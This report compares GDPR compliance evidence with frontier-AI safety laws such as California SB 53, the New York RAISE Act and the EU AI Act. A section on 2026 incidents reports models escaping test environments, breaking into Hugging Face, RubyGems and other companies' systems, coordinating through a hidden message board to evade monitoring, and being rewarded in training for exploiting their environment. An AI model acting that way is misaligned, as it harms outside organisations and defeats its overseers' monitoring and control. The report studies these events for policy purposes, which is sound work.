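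Many officers had little chance to influence decisions. A quarter had no specific time set aside for data protection, and only about one in ten usually joined a new project at the start. One complained that the organisation seemed to think it had met its responsibility by appointing a data protection officer. These officers sound much less powerful than the American privacy leaders whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed, and more like those in Waldman's account.

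Lack of legal knowledge doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of Swedish officers who named unclear provisions as a major challenge fell from 45% to 29%. The share who said their organisation saw the GDPR as an obstacle rose from 36% to 49%. Different people answered the two surveys, so the exact changes are uncertain. Still, one would expect this pattern if organisations had learned what the law requires and then found that it interfered with their other goals.

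### What regulators learned by asking

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, coordinates a joint review of one subject each year. In the 2023 review, 25 authorities examined data protection officers and collected more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the skills and training they needed and were not told how to do their job. In its January 2024 report, the Board also found that some officers had too few resources, some had not been given all the tasks the law assigns to them, and some did not report to top management.

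The 2024 review covered the right of access, which lets people obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Thirty-two authorities took part and 1,185 organisations responded. About two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high. The 2025 review covered the right to have data erased. Organisations reported difficulty with backups and with deciding how long to keep data.

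Regulators know the law better than survey respondents do, and organisations have some reason not to lie to them. But much of the evidence came from questionnaires in which organisations described their own procedures, and an organisation can truthfully describe a good written procedure for access requests while ignoring the requests.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in academic research. They reviewed 125 empirical articles on EU data protection law, published up to March 2022, and concluded that most of the evidence was self-reported or came from publicly available data.

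### Testing whether websites respect a refusal

Cookie banners are one of the few places where outsiders can compare what a company promises with what it does. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that advertisers can recognise the same person elsewhere. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for non-essential cookies. The GDPR defines what counts as consent and requires the organisation to be able to show that the person gave it.

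*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners on 680 popular UK websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent software. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three of the study's minimum conditions: visitors had to consent explicitly, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and the banner could not contain pre-ticked boxes. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

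A cookie banner could look compliant and have no effect on what the site does, so *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined the consent signal that websites store to record a visitor's choice. Advertisers read this signal to learn whether they have permission. The paper found 141 sites that recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. It also found 27 that recorded consent after an explicit refusal, so the record that should demonstrate their compliance was false.

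The largest of these tests is *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024) by Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, which covered 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Their software found each site's cookie notice, worked through its settings, refused consent, recorded which cookies the site used anyway and classified them by purpose. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected data despite the refusal.

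"Probably" is necessary because the software inferred each cookie's purpose, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers couldn't see what companies did with the data. But classification errors are unlikely to explain most of so high a figure. Some of the gap may be accidental, for example when a web designer installs a banner and never connects it to the advertising software. This is still policy–practice decoupling, because the website doesn't follow the rule stated in its banner.

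### Asking companies for data

Researchers can test the right of access by sending real requests. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann did this in three rounds between 2015 and 2019 for *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020). They installed 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, used them and then asked the companies for their data without revealing the study. Depending on the round, companies fulfilled 15% to 53% of the requests, and 19% to 26% of the companies could not be reached or never replied. Some of the other replies were misleading.

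App companies fulfilled a smaller share of requests in the last round than when the GDPR took effect more than a year earlier. Perhaps they prepared for the deadline and then lost interest, but one study of apps isn't enough to establish that. Many app companies are small, so a bank or hospital might do better.

noyb reports a worse result from its own requests, more than 90% of which companies did not answer fully and on time. It doesn't state how many requests it sent, and an organisation that looks for violations is likely to write to companies it already suspects. Both results are nevertheless hard to reconcile with the regulators' mostly favourable ratings. Organisations that answer a regulator's questionnaire may be better than average at answering letters generally. They may also have described how they handle requests when everything goes to plan.

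### Practices that did change

The best evidence that companies changed what they do with data comes from a cloud-computing provider's records. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of these records to compare EU companies with similar companies in the United States. After the GDPR took effect, EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less data processing than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

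With a 26% gap, EU companies may have increased their storage more slowly than American companies rather than deleted a quarter of their data. For example, if American companies doubled their storage from 100 to 200 units, similar EU companies would have gone from 100 to 148.

These figures come from the cloud provider's records rather than the companies' own reports, and a policy that nobody followed would not have reduced a cloud bill. But it is unclear from the records whether the missing data was personal, let alone sensitive, and companies may have moved some of it to their own servers. Storing less is also only one of the law's aims, since an insurer could delete thousands of old photographs and still misuse the ones it kept.

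Studies of online tracking found smaller or shorter effects. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, these sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, for EU visitors. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, although the GDPR's effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most.

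Privacy policies and cookie notices lasted better. Degeling, Utz and colleagues monitored 6,579 websites across the EU for *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019). By 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, 84.5% had a privacy policy. That was only about five percentage points more than when the monitoring began, though in some countries up to 15.7% of sites had added one. Cookie notices had also become more common, with 62.1% of the sites displaying one.

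In *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Kollnig, Binns and colleagues compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found little change in how many contained tracking software. This gives no sign that developers responded to the law by removing trackers. It doesn't prove that tracking continued at the same rate, because the software might stay inactive until a user consents.

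Consent did have an effect where refusing actually stopped the tracking. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) examined an intermediary that collects data from online travel sites and found that the GDPR's consent requirement reduced the number of consumers the intermediary could observe by 12.5%. It could follow the remaining consumers for longer, which made each of them more valuable to advertisers. The researchers' explanation is that people who cared about privacy used to delete their cookies, so they kept reappearing as new visitors. Once they could refuse tracking, they left the data altogether, and the remaining data was easier to interpret.

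### Did the paperwork or the rules cause the changes?

The evidence allows some reasonable guesses about the effects of the accountability duties, but none of these studies can separate them from the effects of the rest of the GDPR, because everything took effect on the same day. Li and colleagues also warn against judging the whole law by a finding about one part of it, such as consent.

The number of observed travel customers probably fell because of the consent rule. When a consumer clicked a button, the tracking stopped, whether or not the company kept an inventory of its data. The privacy policies and banners, by contrast, were paperwork, and their spread had no obvious lasting effect on tracking.

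The drop in storage is harder to attribute, because either the rule against keeping data longer than necessary or the inventory could explain it. To fill in a record of processing, someone at the insurer has to find out which departments hold customer data and why. They may find three copies of the same claim files and an old marketing database that nobody uses. Writing down a deletion date also requires people to decide when to delete the data, which they would otherwise put off.

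Paperwork can also change practice just by being a burden. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the companies responded as if the cost of data had risen by 20%. Part of that increase may be the time staff spend documenting each collection of data. A manager who has to complete a form for every new database has a reason to create fewer of them, even if nobody reads the form. That would be a real effect of the accountability duty, but a crude one, because the form discourages useful and harmless databases as well as risky ones.

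The professionals in noyb's second survey valued some documents much more than others, so the distinction between paperwork and substance may matter less than who can check the document. A reply to an access request goes to a person who knows some of the facts. For example, a policyholder who asks her insurer for her file will notice if a letter she sent is missing. An impact assessment stays with the organisation that wrote it and wanted the project to go ahead, and the GDPR does not require anyone to publish it.

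Public visibility isn't enough to change practice, as cookie banners show. A visitor who clicks "reject" sees the banner disappear and reasonably assumes that her choice took effect. To check, she would have to inspect her browser's storage and know what each cookie does. Companies added the banners, but mainly researchers with special software could tell whether the banners controlled any cookies.

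The GDPR's maximum fine for breaching its basic principles or people's rights is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is twice the maximum for failing to keep records, carry out an impact assessment or appoint a data protection officer. But accountability is one of those basic principles, and it is much easier to prove that a record is missing than that a photograph was unnecessary.

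### The EU reduces the record-keeping duty

EU legislators have since decided that some of the records are not worth the effort. The GDPR already exempted organisations with fewer than 250 employees, but not for regular processing such as payroll. Nearly every employer runs a payroll, so few could rely on the exemption fully.

In late November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a wider exemption as part of the Omnibus IV package. According to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), the package will come into force once the Council, which represents the member states, formally adopts it. Roccia explains in *A view from Brussels* that the exemption will extend to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and either a turnover of up to €200 million or total assets of up to €172 million. The Commission had proposed a limit of 750 employees, according to a European Parliament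 summary.

Companies will still need records for processing that is likely to create a high risk. Those that must have a data protection officer will also still need records, unless the processing is incidental to their main business and unlikely to be high-risk. Public authorities get no exemption. Even if the insurer were small enough for the exemption, it would probably still have to keep a record for its AI tool.

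Roccia expects the change to achieve "barely anything", since companies must still work out which of their processing is high-risk and many will want an inventory for their own purposes. noyb reaches a similar conclusion from its second survey, in which 43% of professionals at companies with fewer than 250 employees said they spent more than a fifth of their time on records. It infers that companies keep records even when the law doesn't require them to. This is doubtful because the old exemption was so narrow that most of these companies probably had to keep them.

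AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected to the record-keeping exemption on the grounds that records help companies understand how they use data, including in AI applications. This argument is stronger for a company that has never made an inventory than for one that updates the same spreadsheet every year, but the exemption treats both alike.

A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would change more of the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, so the text may still change. The Commission's original version would restrict the right of access and require companies to report only high-risk data breaches to the regulator. According to noyb's respondents, answering access requests and reporting breaches take relatively little work and protect people reasonably well, which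 makes these duties odd choices for savings.

The proposal also includes common templates for impact assessments and common lists of the projects that need one. The EU's data protection authorities support this part, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. A list would make it harder for a company to avoid an assessment by deciding that its own project is not risky. A template would save time, but the insurer could still fill it in with the same untested claim that handlers check every recommendation.

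Omnibus IV may help researchers find out what the records achieved. They could compare companies just below the new size limits with companies just above them, before and after the exemption takes effect. If the records had been limiting how much data companies stored, the newly exempt companies should start to store more. The comparison would work only if many of them stopped keeping records, and it would need figures like the cloud provider's.

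## Safety policies that frontier AI developers must publish and follow

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, whereas the GDPR lets companies keep their impact assessments private. Publication lets outsiders compare what a developer promised with what it appears to have done. However, each developer writes its own framework and can change it later.

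### What California requires

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee described an earlier version of SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, contains the law's full text. The strictest duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must describe how they approach ten subjects, including the capabilities at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model the company uses internally gets around oversight.

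A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

The law sets almost no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. A developer must describe its thresholds, for example, but it chooses where to set them. It could probably leave many safeguards to case-by-case judgement and still have a valid framework. The Attorney General can enforce only the specific commitments the developer chooses to make.

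The other duties come with deadlines:

| What a large developer must do | When |
|---|---|
| Review its framework | At least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of its risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
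| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might find several in one release. But even if a fine of a few million dollars were certain, it could cost less than delaying an important model by a week. If the law changes what developers do, bad publicity is more likely to be the reason than the fine.

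*Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends the law's approach on the grounds that governments don't yet know which safety rules work and companies hold most of the technical expertise. California therefore lets companies design their own practices and makes them disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. Singer and colleagues add that the state needs a stronger system for checking developers' claims and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. The incidents of summer 2026 gave some early evidence on this last point.

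### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It initially differed from California's in definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment signed in March 2026 largely aligned the two, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York still requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that builds on both and adds its own requirements. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice because there is no federal law.

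The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework and submit it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable.

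A developer therefore has less to gain from weakening its framework in the EU than in California, where a company that deletes a commitment no longer has to keep it. In the EU, the company would still have to show that it had reduced the risk, though regulators may find it hard to prove that it had not. The EU's sanctions are also much heavier. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million.

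Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), more than 30 developers received them. Developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Soares says these questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The office sent separate requests to developers that had not published summaries of their training data.

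OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). This is a modest sign that the regulator reads what it receives. The office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company can't answer that properly by sending in its policy.

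*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying in September that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". The evidence for this so far is mostly letters, and no fine or restriction on a model appears to have followed by early December 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the requests "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act.

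### Closing a gap by rewriting the policy

Suppose the home insurer had to publish its rule that handlers check every recommendation, and could be fined for breaking it. It could halve the daily target so that handlers have time to check, or it could change the rule to "handlers check recommendations where appropriate". Either change would make practice match policy, but only the lower target would help policyholders.

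SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its safety framework. The developer has to publish the new version and a justification, but no official has to accept the justification. Read literally, the law even lets a company change a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day, and tell the public up to four weeks later.

Developers need some freedom to revise their frameworks, because a threshold that made sense in 2024 may be meaningless for a model two generations later. A framework that nobody could change would soon be obsolete, or would be worded so cautiously that it committed the company to nothing. But it matters whether developers revise a framework because they have learned something about the risks or because a commitment has become inconvenient.

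Gallagher's article gives the view of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies. The article presents a critic's selection of cases and omits revisions that made frameworks stricter. The table combines these cases with a change OpenAI announced in April 2025.

| Developer | What it did | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones | It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly |
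| xAI, August 2025 | Set a limit of 50% on how often a model may lie in a test called MASK, then a week later released a model that scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply, because the model was for coding |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Wrote a separate, less detailed framework to comply with SB 53 | Its older policy would remain as a voluntary one that could go beyond the law |
| Google, February 2026 | Released a much-improved version of its Deep Think mode without publishing new risk evaluations | Evaluations of the underlying model still applied, and it had run additional ones |
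| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | It could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI changed their written policies in these cases. xAI and Google kept theirs and argued that they didn't cover the model in question. This is easier than changing a policy because it requires no public justification. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Letting the same model think for longer can raise its score, so Google's explanation was possible. But a week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model.

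Anthropic's decision to keep two policies is a clearer example of what a law like SB 53 encourages. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y or pause". SB 53 makes the policy a company designates as its framework enforceable, so Anthropic designated a vaguer one and kept the detailed one voluntary. The police agencies Desai studied similarly seemed to avoid formal policies to stay flexible. When Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause two months later, it presumably did not have to justify the change to the state, because the commitment had never been part of the legal framework.

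Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and works at Anthropic, defended the change, arguing that the old commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold means stopping work while competitors continue, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

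This argument is serious and applies well beyond Anthropic. A strict rule can lead developers to measure less honestly, just as an insurer that had to shut down its tool at a 10% error rate would be tempted to measure 9%. A weaker commitment with an honest risk report may be better. But dropping the pause removes only one source of pressure. A developer still wants to release its model, and under any framework with thresholds, it saves time and money by concluding that the model falls below them.

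### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 depended on a judgement of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. A model in that category could help someone do significant damage through hacking.

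Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for any model with high cyber capability, to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If it had not, it broke its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI disputes that it violated the law.

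OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It explained this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. Its tests indicated, and its internal Safety Advisory Group judged, that the model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

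The two sides disagree only about a model that has high cyber capability but cannot work alone for long, which is how OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex. They would agree that a model with both capabilities requires the safeguards, and that a model without high cyber capability does not require them on these grounds.

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and used other tests as a substitute. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to want more than the company's internal judgement, though it doesn't prove that the new model crossed OpenAI's threshold.

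Several people outside the Midas Project rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher says that Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. OpenAI also weakened its case somewhat by acknowledging in its safety report that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

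If the wording was ambiguous, an honest misreading would protect OpenAI from an accusation that it misled the public about its compliance, but not necessarily from one that it broke its rules. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, but not a failure to follow a framework. A court would still have to decide what the rules required, and SB 53 does not settle whether the court should interpret an unclear sentence against the company that wrote it.

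The timing is hardest to defend. OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the release and published a justification, as the law allows. Instead, it announced its interpretation alongside the model that benefited from it. None of this shows the model was dangerous, and OpenAI may be right that the extra safeguards would have achieved little.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public decision appears to have followed by early December 2026, ten months after the release. Until there is one, other developers can reasonably assume that an arguable reading of their own framework is legally safe. An AI developer's interpretation may prevail because nobody rules on it, whereas the employers Edelman studied had to wait decades for judges to accept their interpretation of discrimination law.

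### Models that entered outside systems

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that models from several developers had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents were a more serious challenge for the new laws than a disputed sentence, because outsiders suffered the consequences.

The most serious one involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and compromised part of the platform's infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and later said it was working with the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. It also notified the EU's AI Office.

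OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their own environment.

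In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry stopped accepting new users for four days from 12 May and that its operators deleted over 500 malicious files. Independent security researchers revealed OpenAI's involvement four months later, on 11 September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry but said they had done so for "harmless tasks", and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

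Anthropic and Google had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. According to Soares, Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

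OpenAI's framework was not well suited to preventing such an accident. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "high" capabilities needs adequate safeguards before deployment, but only a model at the top "critical" level also needs them during development. A model that breaks out of a test environment does its damage before deployment. OpenAI could therefore have followed its framework and still had a model hack Hugging Face, which would be means–ends decoupling. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, the company has since said that it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

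California's reporting duty didn't apply to the Hugging Face hack either. State officials said that it fell below the threshold in SB 53, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
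- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face hack, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Only the last category doesn't require harm. The agents arguably evaded OpenAI's monitoring by coordinating through a secret message board, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes. But it is debatable whether this counts as deceiving OpenAI, or whether it showed a higher risk of a catastrophe as large as those the law covers.

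A reporting law with such a high threshold is likely to miss the incidents most useful for preventing a disaster. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because near misses are much more common than crashes. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed, told Pho that the governor should have signed the original.

SB 53 could in principle cover such a case another way, because a developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that doesn't follow its description. But this depends on how specific the description is, which is again up to the developer.

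EU law has a broader reporting duty, but its scope is less certain. Developers must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also did not report another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious" narrowly and report only the worst cases.

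Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models is also disputed. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and lawyers whom Constantin mentions think this exemption covers tests of unreleased models. The Commission maintains that safety duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents might not be. If the lawyers are right, a developer could avoid reporting incidents involving its most capable models during the months when it knows least about them.

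### A safety case that nobody relied on

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a *safety case*, a documented argument that the risks of flying it were acceptable, which Britain's Ministry of Defence required for such aircraft.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that nearly everyone involved had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems, the company that prepared the safety case, left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave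 believed a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

There had also been a warning in 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod and the people responsible for the fleet did not recognise what this implied. Similarly, OpenAI staff saw evidence of the problem in May and June, and the activity continued. In both cases, the written process did not lead to a decision to stop after a warning. This doesn't show that OpenAI treated its framework as paperwork, since organisations that take safety seriously also miss warnings.

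Hardly anyone outside the companies and the ministry could read the Nimrod's safety case, and everyone who saw it had a reason to want it finished. A published safety framework also has readers with no such interest, and a group like the Midas Project can compare it with a safety report within days of a release. If BAE Systems had had to publish its list of hazards, someone would probably have counted how many were still open.

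But SB 53 does not require developers to publish the equivalent of that list. A safety framework corresponds to the ministry's general rules on safety cases, and an outsider who read only those rules would have found nothing wrong with the Nimrod. The closest equivalent to the safety case itself is a developer's assessment of a particular model. The developer publishes a summary of this assessment when it releases the model, but its assessments of internal use go to the state in confidence. At the time of the Hugging Face hack, the most relevant risks were in a test environment that no outsider could examine.

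Outsiders can't enforce the published promise themselves either, because only the Attorney General can sue. They can complain to that office, and employees who know more have some legal protection if they report a violation. Outsiders can also embarrass a company by criticizing it publicly. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, such criticism made OpenAI defend its interpretation in detail and concede that its framework was unclear. No one got that much from BAE Systems before the fire, but OpenAI still kept the model on the market.

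A company can protect itself from such criticism by promising less. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation because OpenAI's framework linked a particular risk level to particular safeguards. That accusation would have been much harder to make if the framework had been as vague as The Midas Project says Anthropic's SB 53 framework is. Publication therefore makes a specific promise more valuable to the public but riskier for the developer, which is a good reason to set some minimum content by law.

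### What developers did after the incidents

Disclosure is better evidence of substantive compliance when it is damaging to the company and outsiders can check it. Much of what OpenAI published in August was damaging. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had little reason to write that it missed earlier warnings, or that its training had rewarded the behaviour that led to the hack. METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's 37-page account.

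The outside review was narrow, however. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, when the attack developed. That leaves out the warnings in May and June, which would show more about how OpenAI makes decisions. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* calls the company's report "checking boxes" and criticizes it for quoting essentially none of the models' or employees' reasoning. The criticism of the missing evidence is fair, but "checking boxes" is too harsh because OpenAI admits in the report that its training was faulty, even if the admission came after the damage.

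Changes to the work itself are stronger evidence than reports. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Altman said that OpenAI had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Idle computing capacity is expensive, so such a pause is unlikely to be just a gesture. OpenAI has since released Astra, and outsiders can't tell how much safer the pause made it.

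It is also unclear whether the laws had much to do with this. OpenAI said it paused because of what it had seen in its models, and the hack had already attracted worldwide attention. SB 53 did not require a report on the incident, and the AI Office could not fine anyone until 2 August. The clearest effect of a law is probably OpenAI's notification to the AI Office, because OpenAI reported the incident that the AI Act most obviously covered and not the lesser ones.

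Euractiv reports that in September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions. Outsiders will be able to test this policy fairly easily, unlike many safety policies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack about a week after the main events, but the public learned of OpenAI's role in the RubyGems incident from someone else, after four months. If the company follows the new framework, it should be the first to announce its next incident, even if it considers that incident harmless.

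## What turns a paper duty into changed work

OpenAI wrote its new framework for reporting incidents after a public embarrassment, and it is too early to know whether staff will follow it. Researchers in older fields have had longer to study such promises, and have tested three things that might lead an organisation to carry out a policy: regulators who check compliance, staff with the authority to insist on it, and rules that suit the work.

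### Regulators who check

In the cost model, inspections matter because they make paper compliance more expensive. Inspectors may also point out a danger that managers had overlooked, which would help even a company that never meant to evade the rules.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined promises much like a safety framework. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the federal air pollution law, to test which facilities complied better with the law after committing to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

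The cost model predicts the effect of close surveillance but not the effect of threats, since a threatened company has more to lose and so should be more likely to follow through. Perhaps a company under threat promises whatever will make the threat go away, while a company that volunteers often means to act anyway. If so, the absence of a threat only shows which companies were already sincere and doesn't make others so. The surveillance result has a similar weakness, because regulators choose which facilities to watch, and those facilities may differ from the rest in other ways.

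If this reading is right, a regulator learns less from compulsory promises than from voluntary ones. When an AI developer published a safety framework in 2023, that was some evidence that its managers cared about safety. California now requires every large developer to publish one, so the existence of a framework is no longer evidence that managers care.

Workplace safety offers a better test of inspections, because regulators have chosen some of the workplaces they inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the regulator had picked at random with 409 similar ones it had not. After inspections, injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the comparison group. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could be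 as small as 2%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected employers lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often.

The regulator chose which firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its causal evidence as only "moderate".

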